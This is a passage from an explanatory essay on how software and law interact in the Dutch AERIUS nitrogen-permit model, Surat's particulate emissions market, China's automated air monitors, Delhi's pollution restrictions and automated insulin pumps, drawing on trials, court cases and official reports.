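The cabinet now plans to introduce the higher limit on 1 July 2027, so Barn B still needs its permit for now. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), published on 3 November, the change depends on final adoption of the cabinet's targets and measures, rules for zones around vulnerable nature, and safeguards against regional increases in deposition. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet wil eerder kleine stikstofuitstoot vergunningvrij* reports that legal experts expect a court to strike down the limit as it did the 2015 exemption, while the minister believes the conditions deal with the legal risk. Nature Today's *Het shifting beleidsbaseline-syndroom* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the plan repeats the faults of earlier failed plans, including too little reduction and no legal guarantees.

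### A region and a single farm

Scientific reviews are more favourable to the model as a whole than to its use for single farms. A 2024 study by the research organisation TNO and the University of Amsterdam found that the modelling in AERIUS meets international standards. The RIVM checks OPS against measurements every year. But those measurements record nitrogen from all sources together, so the RIVM cannot use them to test the share AERIUS assigns to one barn.

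The handbook puts the uncertainty in local background deposition at 70 per cent. Over larger areas the errors partly cancel. If the errors on a hundred hectares were independent, the uncertainty in their average would be 70/√100, or 7 per cent. Real errors are partly shared, for instance when an emission factor is wrong for a whole type of housing, so averaging reduces the uncertainty by less. RIVM (2022) also found less uncertainty in the national figure than in the figure for a hectare or a square kilometre, and identified dry deposition as the largest cause. TNO (2025) compared OPS with other models at national scale for the first time, which is useful for policy but cannot show how well OPS works for one farm.

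According to the handbook, the uncertainty in a single project's contribution is expected to be some tens of per cent, mostly because of uncertainty about the source itself. At 30 per cent, Barn A's true contribution could be from 0.0034 to 0.0064 moles and Barn B's from 0.0036 to 0.0066. The ranges are almost the same, yet only one farmer needs a permit. Comparisons between two versions of the same farm are more reliable because many of the errors affect both. Monitors in the barn could reduce the uncertainty about emissions, but they would not measure where the nitrogen lands.

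Both sides now cite the 2020 report of an official review committee led by Leen Hordijk. The Landsadvocaat cites the committee's view that the 0.005 limit is false certainty, while the Council's advisers cite its view that policy needs the limit anyway, because many small emissions can add up to a large one.

Both points are sound. If 200 projects each added 0.0049 moles to the same hectare, they would add just under 1 mole in total, but at 0.9 moles each they would add 180, which is serious when total deposition is between 1,000 and 4,000. Petersen has a good case that AERIUS cannot reliably establish what one small barn does to one hectare. That doesn't mean the barn does nothing, and counting every small contribution as zero makes the total too low. The cabinet's own safeguards against regional increases only make sense if contributions below the new limit are real.

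### Consistency and false precision

Strong arguments support a single official model. The *AERIUS* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register explains that nobody can measure the effect of an unbuilt barn, and that one calculator gives every applicant the same method and saves advisers' fees. Anyone can run a calculation, and the source code is public. Without AERIUS, a large company could hire consultants to produce a flattering estimate, while a small farmer would have to accept the province's. A common model also gives neighbours and environmental groups something definite to challenge in court.

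The case against AERIUS is mainly about how the law uses it. Deciding how much extra nitrogen an overloaded heath should take so that farmers can build is a political choice, but a figure with three decimals makes it look like a measurement. Raising the limit to 1 mole would be just as much a choice about who may add nitrogen.

Dutch law gives politicians a reason to present the choice as science. The Council's advisers distinguish a policy threshold, which requires a prior assessment of all exempt projects together, from a calculation limit, which supposedly follows from atmospheric science. The 2015 exemption failed as a policy threshold. If judges accept 1 mole as a calculation limit, a similar exemption could return without that assessment. But according to the handbook, AERIUS applies the 0.005 limit in a separate step after the calculation, and programmers can change it without changing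 the model. This suggests that the limit is more a matter of policy than of physics, though Petersen would reply that a result's reliability is also a scientific matter.

### Who holds power over the number

Parliament sets the target, within EU law. The law currently requires half of the nitrogen-sensitive area to be below its critical deposition value, the level above which nature risks damage, by the end of 2030. The cabinet has proposed replacing the deposition targets with emission targets for each sector, to be met by 2035. Farmers would find these easier to influence, because they control how much nitrogen their farms emit but not where it lands. The calculation limit gets less democratic attention, since a minister can set it by regulation without a new act.

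Scientists at the RIVM, the modelling institute, affect thousands of permit applications through their technical decisions, although they do not grant or refuse permits themselves. The institute updates AERIUS every year, and a revised emission factor can change a farm's result even if the barn stays the same.

The permit office, usually the province, formally makes the decision, but its freedom is limited because a permit that ignores the best available science is unlikely to survive an appeal. The courts have the most power to override. They ended the 2015 scheme, accepted the 25-kilometre cut-off and changed the rules on offsetting, and they will probably decide whether the higher limit stands. The Landsadvocaat warns that until a regulation makes that limit compulsory, one province could apply it while another refuses, so the same barn could need a permit in one province but not in the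 other.

Farmers can see more here than tractor owners or users of a commercial data platform can. They can inspect the code, try out other barn designs and enter their own emission factors, and AERIUS deletes the data when they close the browser. Farmers and their opponents can both appeal against a decision, but farmers cannot ignore the result. The state has to obey too, at least in principle, because a court in The Hague ordered it in January 2025 to meet the 2030 target.

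AERIUS gets its power from the law and would be harmless without it. Yet in at least one place, the Algorithm Register, officials have paid little attention to its effects on people. The register has a category for "impactful algorithms", but the April 2025 entry for AERIUS puts it under "other algorithms" and leaves the impact assessment field empty.

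## Automatic pollution monitors and the emissions market in Surat

Inspectors in India have usually measured a factory's smoke for half an hour on an occasional visit. A continuous emissions monitor stays in the chimney and sends readings to the regulator day and night. It is about as narrow as a system can be, since it measures one thing and operates nothing. Whether the air gets cleaner depends on the legal consequences of high readings and on how easily people who would face them can interfere with the monitor or its data.

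### From a dusty chimney to kilograms

A particulate monitor does not weigh dust. Some types shine a light across the chimney and measure how much of it the particles scatter or block. Others measure the electric charge that passing particles leave on a metal rod. Either way the result is an electrical signal, and engineers have to calibrate the device to turn that signal into an amount of dust. They draw chimney gas through a filter, weigh the filter before and after, and note the monitor's signal during the test. After several tests at different dust levels, they fit a line:

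*C* = *a* + *b* × *s*

Here *C* is the dust concentration, *s* is the signal, and *a* and *b* are constants. If a signal of 20 corresponds to 100 milligrams per cubic metre and a signal of 40 to 200, then *a* is 0 and *b* is 5. A signal of 30 therefore means 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the usual legal limit in India.

The line holds only for dust like that in the tests. If the factory switches to coal with finer ash, the same mass may scatter more light, and the monitor will read too high until someone recalibrates it. Laboratories can also cheat during calibration. If one understated the dust on its filters by a fifth, *b* would be 4 instead of 5, and every later reading would be 20 per cent too low.

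The software calculates the load, meaning the total mass of dust emitted, by multiplying the concentration by the gas flow and the running time. At 150 milligrams per cubic metre and 20,000 cubic metres an hour, a chimney emits 3 kilograms an hour. A plant that runs eight hours a day therefore emits 24 kilograms a day, and one that runs around the clock emits 72. A limit on concentration treats the two plants alike, although the second emits three times as much dust. Tejas Patel, an official at the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator for a state in western India, gives this as a reason for regulating load instead. His slides, Patel (2021), *Emissions Trading Scheme*, also mention sparse data from manual sampling and a shortage of staff.

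### Gaps in the data

Power cuts, internet failures and broken parts can interrupt a monitor's readings, and so can a factory owner who wants to keep high emissions off the record. Suppose a plant emits 20 kilograms on each of 25 ordinary days and 60 kilograms on each of 5 dirty days, for a total of 800 kilograms. If its monitor is offline on the dirty days, the recorded total depends on how the regulator fills in the missing readings.

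| Rule for the missing days | Recorded total |
|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 500 kg |
| Use the plant's average on its other days | 600 kg |
| Use a deliberately high figure, here 80 kg a day | 900 kg |

An owner gains by unplugging the monitor on high-pollution days under the first two rules, but loses under the third. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), four economists who helped design Surat's emissions market, report in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* that the regulator chose a rule of the third kind. The replacement figures became harsher as the share of missing data rose. The rule ignored the cause of a gap, so a plant was penalised as much for a power cut as for unplugging its monitor.

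This fixed rule worked well against cheating, but it could not handle unforeseen events, and it went wrong after India's first Covid lockdown. When the market reopened in December 2020, many plants were still closed, and the software assigned them high emissions although they were burning nothing. The plants petitioned the regulator, which had to override the rule by giving them extra permits to cover dust they had not emitted. Without those permits, 37 plants would have broken the market's rules.

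### The randomised trial

Surat has about 7 million people and a large textile industry that runs on coal-fired boilers. Under the old rules, plants had to install pollution controls and keep the dust concentration in their chimneys below a limit. All had installed some equipment, but roughly 30 per cent exceeded the limit. The regulator could close a plant, but it used its most severe penalties rarely and unpredictably.

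The trial covered large plants that burned solid fuel, mostly coal, and all of them had to install monitors. The researchers randomly assigned 342 plants to the market or to the old rules. The regulator then removed plants that were closed or ran only part of the year, which left 162 in the market and 156 under the old rules. Because both groups had monitors, the trial compared two ways of using the readings.

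In an earlier randomised trial, the monitors alone had no effect on emissions. This was because the law at the time allowed penalties only on the basis of samples that an inspector took in person, so a plant could send the regulator readings above the legal limit every day without legal consequences.

In the market, each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulates. A compliance period lasted four to six weeks and went as follows:

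1. The regulator set a cap on the total emissions of all the plants in the market.
2. It gave away 80 per cent of the permits in proportion to boiler capacity and offered the rest at auction, starting at a floor price of 5 rupees.
3. Every Tuesday, plants could bid for permits or offer to sell them. Between auctions they could trade at the latest auction price.
4. After the period ended, plants had one more week to trade. The market operator then compared each plant's permits with its recorded emissions.
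5. A plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, which came out of a deposit it had made beforehand. This was twice the ceiling price at which the regulator would sell extra permits.

The auction software found the lowest price at which sellers offered at least as many permits as buyers wanted. For example, three plants might each offer 100 permits, at 6, 9 and 14 rupees. One buyer wants 150 permits and will pay up to 12 rupees each, and another wants 100 and will pay up to 8. At 8 rupees, buyers want 250 permits and sellers offer only 100. At 9 rupees, the second buyer drops out and the second seller comes in, so sellers offer 200 permits, buyers want 150, and the software sets the price at 9 rupees.

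The regulator first set the cap at 280 tonnes a month, assuming that every plant always ran at full capacity and emitted at the legal concentration limit. Once the monitors showed that real emissions were lower, it reduced the cap in steps to 170 tonnes. The market ran for ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break of more than eight months because of Covid.

### How trading saves money

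Suppose two plants must each cut their dust emissions by 10 kilograms. The first can do it for 2 rupees a kilogram and the second for 5. If each makes its own cut, the total cost is 20 + 50 = 70 rupees. If the first plant cuts all 20 kilograms, the same reduction costs 40 rupees.

The first plant will do this only if someone pays it. At a permit price of 3.50 rupees, the second plant buys 10 permits for 35 rupees and saves 15. The first plant spends 20 on its additional cut, receives 35, and gains 15. The main attraction of a market is that the regulator doesn't need to know either plant's costs. A rule ordering the plant with the lower costs to make all the cuts would save the same amount, but the regulator would have to find out which plant that was, and neither owner would have any reason to admit to having lower costs.

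Greenstone and colleagues estimate the same effect for two real plants, which they call Surat Polyfilm and Mahadev Textiles. If each could emit at most 1,090 kilograms, the last kilogram of reduction would cost Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev about 14. If they could trade permits at 11.25 rupees per kilogram, Polyfilm would cut its emissions to 366 kilograms and Mahadev would raise its emissions to 1,814. Both would save money, and their combined emissions would stay the same.

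People who live beside Mahadev might object to this. The researchers think local pollution is unlikely to rise, because the plants are on average 11 kilometres apart and dust from a tall chimney spreads much further than that. This argument is reasonable for the city as a whole, but less reassuring for someone who lives across the road from a plant that buys many permits.

### Results in Surat

The researchers estimate that emissions were 20 to 30 per cent lower than in the control group. The range depends mainly on how they filled gaps in the data, where they wanted fair estimates rather than punitive ones. They worked in logarithms and appear to have read the results directly as percentages. An exact conversion gives a reduction of about 16 to 27 per cent, which is slightly smaller but still large.

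The estimate is less certain for two reasons. Twenty control plants never sent a single day of readings, compared with six market plants, so the groups that could be compared were less alike than those randomly assigned. More seriously, market plants had to hold a permit for every kilogram their monitors recorded, while control plants paid nothing for a high reading. Market plants therefore had more reason to tamper with their monitors, and successful tampering would look the same as cleaner production. Unannounced manual samples at both groups of plants would be the best check.

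The reduction is probably real, but trading was not its only cause. The treatment replaced a limit on concentration with one on load, introduced automatic fines, and allowed trading, all at once. The regulator also tightened the cap during the treatment. Automatic fines without trading might have cut emissions about as much, although at a higher cost.

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases, or 97 per cent without the extra permits after the lockdown. Before the trial, only 66 per cent of these plants had met the concentration limit. These figures measure compliance with different rules, and a very dirty plant could comply with the new one by buying permits. Still, the fines worked. In the first period, two plants held too few permits. One had emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for 1,456 and had not paid its deposit. The regulator ordered it to close, collected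 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and let it reopen after two weeks.

The researchers estimate that the market lowered the running cost of pollution control by 11 per cent for the same level of emissions. They inferred each plant's costs from 8,433 bids, so this figure, unlike the drop in emissions, depends on a model. It also excludes the monitors, which cost about $5,000 per plant a year. With a 30 per cent cut in emissions, a plant would save about $650 a year on pollution control, so plants and the regulator together would still pay about $4,350 more per plant each year than before.

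The researchers estimate that the health benefits would be worth at least 25 times the costs if the market covered all 906 plants in Surat that burn solid fuel. They projected this from other studies of pollution and mortality because the trial did not measure deaths. The market would be worth having even if the true ratio were much lower, but it would not make Surat's air clean. Industry causes about a third of the city's fine-particle pollution, so a 30 per cent cut at every plant would lower the average from 88.5 to about 80 micrograms per cubic metre, still far above India's standard of 40 and the World Health Organization's of 5.

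The four economists also sit on the committee that oversees the market, which is a reason to want an independent replication. They have published their data, so other researchers can at least check the analysis.

### Expansion to other cities

The regulator brought Surat's control plants into the market in September 2022, which was good for the city but ended the comparison. A second market opened in Ahmedabad, the largest city in Gujarat, in September 2023. The state government had told its assembly this market would cover 203 plants in two phases, according to DeshGujarat's *Surat’s Emission Trading Scheme to be introduced in Ahmedabad, Rajkot and Vadodara* (2023). Neighbouring Maharashtra is developing a market for sulphur dioxide.

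Officials have promised more than the trial can support. The Secretariat's *Gujarat Set To Roll Out ETS Statewide After Surat, Ahmedabad Success* reports plans to extend the market to six more industrial areas and a goal of improving the air quality index by 35 to 50 per cent by March 2026. Even if every factory in Surat stopped emitting, fine-particle pollution there would fall by only about a third, so emissions markets could not reach that goal alone. An outside commentator in *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* says it may take years before the system makes a noticeable difference in India.

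### The day China automated its city monitors

The official who reports a city's air pollution may also be the one who has to reduce it. In China, the central government rewarded local governments that met its air quality targets, but the local governments reported their own results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). The central government suspected that some were tampering with the data, so it introduced monitors that sent readings automatically.

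Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, tested that suspicion using the dates when cities switched to automatic monitoring. Their method, regression discontinuity, compares readings just before and just after a cut-off, here the day of the switch. The weather and the factories should be much the same on both sides of that day, so real pollution should change little, and a sudden jump in reported pollution must come from the reporting. Cities switched on different dates, so a single smoggy week could not explain a jump in all of them.

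Across 654 such comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, a city that used to report 100 micrograms really had 135, so its reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

A jump in readings alone doesn't prove dishonesty, because a new instrument can give higher readings than an old one. But Greenstone, He and colleagues found that the jump was larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. This pattern fits deliberate under-reporting, since officials in the most polluted cities had the most reason to do it. Poorer cities may also have had worse equipment before the switch, which would explain part of the pattern. Much of the jump probably came from officials who had been lowering the numbers.

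After the switch to automatic monitors, more people searched online for face masks and air filters. This suggests that the false figures had led residents to believe the air was cleaner than it was, and so to protect themselves too little.

### Cleaner air for the monitor only

Automatic monitors stop officials from typing in lower numbers, but officials can still tamper with the air around the inlet. Chinese courts have jailed officials in Xi'an who stuffed cotton yarn into automatic monitors, and others in Linfen who blocked the inlets and sprayed the stations with water. In these cases, the instruments could work perfectly and still misrepresent the city's air.

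When the law depends on a threshold, interfering with a few monitors can keep restrictions from starting. Suppose a city's index is the average of ten monitors that all read 310, and restrictions begin at 301. If water sprays bring two monitors down to 240, the average falls to 296 and the restrictions never start. Intent can be hard to prove because spraying water is also an ordinary way to control road dust.

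The lasting jump in China's readings suggests that such tricks did not cancel most of the improvement, at least during the study. Interfering with a monitor's surroundings is harder than changing a figure in a report, because it takes equipment and accomplices and can leave witnesses. Regulators can make it harder still by comparing each monitor's readings with those of nearby monitors and sending inspectors when one suddenly reads much lower. Simple software can make the comparison, but the inspectors have to be independent of the local government.

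### Delhi's pollution stages

In Delhi, pollution readings can trigger bans on building work and driving. The Graded Response Action Plan, which covers the capital and the surrounding region, has four stages based on the air quality index (Gupta, 2026, *Delhi-NCR Air Quality Turns ‘Very Poor’ For First Time This Season*). Stage I covers readings from 201 to 300, Stage II from 301 to 400, Stage III from 401 to 450, and Stage IV anything above 450.

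People decide when to impose the restrictions, so the system is not a fully automatic control loop. A sub-committee of the Commission for Air Quality Management, which has legal powers under a 2021 act, reviews the index readings and weather forecasts and then decides whether to order a stage of restrictions. It can act before the index reaches a threshold, and it can also choose to wait.

| Date | Air quality index | Restrictions |
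|---|---|---|
| 11 November 2025 | 425, up from 362 the day before | Stage III begins |
| 16 January 2026 | 354, with worse air forecast | Stage III begins early |
| 2 November 2026 | 324, up from 117 two days before | Stage II begins |
| 6 November 2026 | 382, with worse air forecast | Stage III begins early |
| 17 November 2026 | 204 | Stage III ends, Stages I and II stay |
| 26 November 2026 | 226 | Stage II still in force |
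| 5 December 2026 | 314 | Stages I and II in force |

In November 2025, the sub-committee ordered Stage III only once the index had passed 400, as Mint's *Delhi air quality turns ‘severe’, Govt invokes stricter anti-pollution measures* (2025) reports. Two months later it acted at 354, although the Stage III threshold was still 400. By then protesters, courts and legislators had criticised how the commission was using its powers, according to Hindustan Times' *With Delhi’s AQI forecast to worsen, CAQM rolls out Grap Stage 3*. Public pressure seems to have made the sub-committee willing to act earlier, which a forecasting model could not have done.

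The commission acted early again on 6 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *GRAP-3 Curbs Imposed In Delhi-NCR* (2026) reports that a government institute had forecast "severe" air, meaning an index above 400, for the next three days. Acting on forecasts makes sense because a ban on building work can't remove dust already in the air, but it also makes the decision harder to judge afterwards. If the index doesn't rise above 400, the restrictions may have worked, the wind may have picked up, or the forecast may have been wrong.

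The commission also added restrictions that didn't depend on daily readings. After reviewing pollution in every November from 2018 to 2025, it limited dusty construction and office attendance from 5 to 20 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Delhi-NCR Pollution Curbs Eased As CAQM Revokes GRAP Stage III* (2026). Restricting activity on fixed dates is a very simple algorithm, but it may be a sensible one for a problem that returns every November.

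Ending a stage also takes judgement. Outlook India's *Delhi AQI Stays 'Poor' At 226 As GRAP Stage II Continues* (2026) shows Stage II still in force well below the level at which it normally starts. A thermostat also switches on and off at different levels, but in Delhi a committee decides how wide the gap should be.

### Whether the restrictions cleaned Delhi's air

The index fell from 382 to 204 in the eleven days after Stage III began in November 2026. It had nearly tripled in the two days to 2 November, which the commission blamed on the weather, so a change in the weather could also explain the fall. Delhi has no control group like the one in Surat, so these figures don't show how much of the fall the restrictions caused.

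By 5 December, the index was back above 300 with Stages I and II in force. ETV Bharat's *Delhi NCR Air Pollution Remains High, AQI Crosses 400 At DTU* (2026) attributes an estimated 23 per cent of the previous day's fine particles to vehicles, the largest source, 15 per cent to burning wood, dung and crop waste, and 12 per cent to burning rubbish. Restricting some vehicles could therefore remove only a modest share, although exhaust gases also form more particles later. Singh reports in *Grap III invoked in Delhi-NCR as AQI continues to remain 'very poor'* that India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, asked on the day Stage III began why pollution kept rising despite all the measures.

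The disruption is easier to identify. Mint's *GRAP-3 in Delhi-NCR* (2026) explains that Stage III bans older petrol and diesel cars in Delhi and five neighbouring districts, stops non-essential construction, and shuts stone crushers that don't use approved fuels. Young children may have to take lessons at home. Work on metro lines, hospitals and other essential projects can continue, and people can still drive newer or electric cars.

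The burden probably falls hardest on people with little money. A family with an old car may be unable to afford a newer one, and a building labourer on a daily wage earns nothing while the site is closed. A separate ban keeps many older vehicles registered outside Delhi from entering the city between 1 November 2026 and 31 January 2027, according to India TV's *GRAP-III restrictions imposed across Delhi-NCR as air quality deteriorates ahead of Diwali* (2026). Delaying a stage also does harm, but that harm is spread among everyone who breathes the air and is not billed to anyone.

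### What the software did and what the law did

In all three places, the software had a small job and the law supplied the force.

| | Surat | Chinese cities | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software do? | Recorded emissions, filled gaps and matched trades | Recorded pollution and sent the readings on | Calculated the index and forecast the weather and pollution |
| What did law and officials do? | Set the cap, fined plants and closed one | Set targets and rewarded cities that met them | Chose the thresholds, ordered each stage and enforced it |
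| Who sets the target? | The state regulator | The central government | The commission |
| Who can override? | The regulator, as it did after the lockdown | The central government, or local officials who tamper | The commission, under pressure from courts and the public |
| Who sees the data? | The regulator and the market operator, with each plant seeing its own | The central government and the public | The public |
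| Who must obey? | The plants in the market | Local governments | Drivers, builders, factories, schools and some offices |

In the first two cases, power shifted among people and institutions, and no machine gained any. Surat's inspectors lost some of their discretion because a fixed fine replaced a choice about whether to punish. Plant owners could now decide how much pollution to cut and how many permits to buy, while the regulator could tighten a single cap for all of them. In China, local officials lost much of their control over pollution data to the central government, and residents got more accurate information about the air they were breathing.

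Most people would probably welcome these changes, since the old arrangements let polluters and officials hide the truth, but the new ones can still exclude residents. Greenstone and colleagues list members of Surat's oversight committee from the regulator, the exchange, industry and the research team, and none represents residents. People who live near the plants have no direct vote on the cap, although its level matters most to them.

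## Insulin pumps that set their own dose

People who wear automated insulin pumps have usually asked for them, whereas a factory owner may not want a monitor recording the emissions from the chimney. The pump is therefore a good test of whether people can gain freedom by handing decisions to a machine. It is also a hard test of the software, because a wrong dose can put the wearer in hospital the same night.

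In type 1 diabetes, the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. Without insulin, glucose builds up, and within hours or days the blood can become dangerously acidic (diabetic ketoacidosis). Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, unconsciousness and occasionally death. People with the disease must take insulin for life, and the right amount changes with food, exercise, illness and stress. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, describes the frequent adjustments as a considerable cognitive burden.

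### From a sensor reading to a dose

Automated insulin delivery uses a control loop to do much of the work of dosing insulin. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a controller in the pump or on a phone forecasts glucose levels, and the pump delivers insulin through a small tube under the skin. Most systems are hybrid closed loops, which automatically adjust the background supply of insulin, called basal insulin. Many also add small corrections. The wearer still has to enter the carbohydrates in a meal and give a larger dose, called a bolus, before eating.

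Suppose glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. Half a unit from an earlier dose is still active in the body. A simple correction rule gives

dose = (180 − 110) / 50 − 0.5 = 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 units

The 1.4 units come from proportional control, as in the thermostat, with *K* equal to one-fiftieth of a unit per mg/dL. The subtraction matters because insulin under the skin keeps working for several hours. If the software took a reading every five minutes and ignored the insulin it had already given, it would give 1.4 units three times in the first ten minutes, while glucose had hardly moved. Those 4.2 units could lower glucose by 210 mg/dL, which is more than the person's current level.

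Proportional control also does not account for where glucose is heading. If glucose is 120 and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, the rule gives another 0.2 units when no earlier insulin is active, even though glucose will be 60 in half an hour if the fall continues. To address this, some controllers add a term for how fast the error is changing and another for how long it has lasted. Others use predictive control, which is also used in greenhouses and traffic signals. In this example, a predictive controller would reduce or stop the basal insulin.

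The Control-IQ+ software forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*. Loop, a program patients wrote for themselves, bases its forecast on the insulin already delivered, the carbohydrates the user has entered, the recent glucose trend, and the errors in its earlier forecasts.

All of this depends on the sensor. In the table below, true glucose is 180 in every row, and the other numbers are the same as before.

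| Sensor reading | Extra insulin | Where true glucose ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 180, correct | 0.9 units | 110 |
| 240, which is 60 too high | 2.1 units | 50 |
| 120, which is 60 too low | None | 155 |

With the high reading, the person gets more than twice the right dose and ends up with dangerously low glucose. If the sensor's error stays the same, the loop won't correct the overdose, because the sensor will then read 110, the target. A falsely low reading is less dangerous at first, but if it persists, the pump keeps giving too little insulin.

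### Why meals are difficult

Suppose the same person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and eats 60 grams. The meal calls for 6 units, but if glucose has risen from 110 to only 130 after the first few minutes, the correction rule gives 0.4. Insulin delivered once the rise is unmistakable comes too late. Marc Breton of the University of Virginia says in Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* that glucose rises quickly after a meal and that insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to match it.

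The controller can't safely give a large dose at the first sign of a rise in glucose, because the rise may be sensor noise and a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. With insulin alone, the controller can only stop delivering more and wait. Some experimental pumps also carry glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so the controller can correct low glucose as well as high.

Announcing the meal solves much of the timing problem but relies on the wearer to count carbohydrates correctly. Someone who enters 40 grams instead of 60 gets 2 units too few, which leaves glucose 100 mg/dL too high until the software corrects it. People also forget to enter meals.

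### The main trial of closed-loop control

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test. The researchers randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 at seven American university centres. For six months, 112 of them used Tandem's Control-IQ, a hybrid system, and the other 56 used a glucose sensor and a pump without automated control. This was a demanding comparison because both groups could see their glucose all day.

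The main outcome was time in range, the percentage of time that the sensor showed glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the closed loop and stayed at 59 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the gain at 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. People using the closed loop also spent 13 fewer minutes a day with low glucose, below 70 mg/dL.

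The advantage was largest at night, when nobody is eating and the software controls glucose mostly on its own. At 5 a.m., median time in range was 89 per cent with the closed loop and 62 per cent without it.

There were 17 adverse events in the closed-loop group and 2 in the control group, which was half the size. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. One closed-loop user developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed. Similar failures caused almost all the other high-glucose episodes counted as adverse events. The three remaining events were hospital stays for concussion, an ear infection and heart surgery.

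Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain the difference. Their data support this, since closed-loop users had raised ketones, an early sign of ketoacidosis, on 0.07 per cent of days, compared with 0.15 per cent in the control group. Even so, 112 people over six months are too few to reveal rare dangers.

The participants also had unusual advantages. Before the trial, 79 per cent used a pump and 70 per cent a glucose sensor, and most of those who reported their household income put it at $100,000 or more. A US government institute paid for the trial, but Tandem supplied the closed-loop equipment and several researchers had financial ties to the industry.

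Later studies suggest that other people benefit too. *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* (2025) reports that time in range rose from 34 to 60 per cent among adults who began with much higher glucose. The study had no control group, and extra training may also have helped new users, but the gain is too large to dismiss. A 2025 analysis of 37 randomised trials, *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, found that average time in range was 71 per cent in studies of adults, which still left them outside the range for about seven hours a day, and 64 per cent in studies of children and teenagers.

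### Systems that don't need to know about meals

Several groups now want to remove the meal announcement. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had 73 adults use an open-source system for 12 weeks, announcing meals as usual, then randomly assigned half of them to stop. After another 12 weeks, time in range was 66 per cent without announcements and 69 per cent with them. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, though the true effect of stopping could plausibly be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2. Many people would accept a 2-point loss to stop counting carbohydrates.

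*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) adds that the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, so the results may not apply to everyone. It also describes a smaller study at a residential camp, where 16 adolescents spent three days with each of three methods: exact carbohydrate counts, rough descriptions of meals, and no announcement of meals. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 per cent with all three, but three days at a camp can't show how well a system works during school, parties and exams.

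Commercial versions have begun to appear. On 8 January 2026, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval for software that needs neither carbohydrate counts nor meal boluses. In March, mylife Diabetes Care (2026) introduced it as CamAPS Liberty, a mode that users turn on in an existing app. It is not for pregnant women or children under 13. Diabeloop, a French company, has clearance in the United States and Europe for a system in which announcing meals is optional. The company warns that glucose control may be worse when users don't announce them.

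Other early results fit the warning. Close Concerns, a diabetes news service, reports that users of an experimental MiniMed system had their glucose in range 74 per cent of the time without announcing meals, and 78 to 79 per cent when they could add boluses themselves. CamAPS Liberty improved on manual pump use but didn't reach the usual goal of more than 70 per cent time in range. People who often miss their boluses probably have the most to gain, because the software only has to do better than their actual dosing.

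The name "fully closed loop" also overstates how automatic these systems are. Lal and colleagues point out that users who don't have to announce meals still have to deal with exercise, illness and broken equipment. Exercise can make the body much more sensitive to insulin the pump has already delivered, so the wearer has to tell the software before exercising. The researchers add that people may forget to do this once they no longer announce meals, and that the extra step could discourage them from exercising.

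### When the software or the sensor fails

In March 2019, partway through their trial, Brown and colleagues found an error in the closed-loop software. The software sometimes stopped insulin for up to several hours, or gave a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. They suspended automatic control for 33 people, for a median of two weeks, until an update was ready. Nobody was seriously harmed, partly because participants could go back to controlling the pump themselves.

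Sensor faults can affect far more people. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about 3 million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors in the United States, after internal tests showed that some could give falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line. It had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, none in the United States.

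In February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave its most serious classification to Abbott's recall of glucose monitor sensors. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026.

A person who trusts a falsely low reading may skip insulin or eat sugar they don't need. A pump connected to the sensor could make the first mistake automatically, by reducing or stopping insulin. The notices don't separate people who used automated pumps from people who calculated their own doses, so they don't show whether automation reduced or increased the harm.

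The reports were a good reason to withdraw the sensors, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous the sensors were. Abbott describes the events only as "potentially associated" with the fault. A person with diabetes can fall ill for unrelated reasons while wearing a bad sensor, and some injuries that a sensor did cause may never be reported. The rise from 736 to 860 may partly reflect publicity. Abbott estimated that about half of the American sensors had expired or been used. The 57 events would be roughly 4 for every 100,000 of those, but nobody knows how many of them were faulty, so the rate of harm per faulty sensor is unknown.

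The simplest check is a finger-prick test with a separate glucose meter, which Abbott and the FDA recommend when a reading doesn't match how the person feels. Few people do this often once they trust their sensor. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, the typical closed-loop user did a finger-prick test about once every five days.

### Patients who built their own

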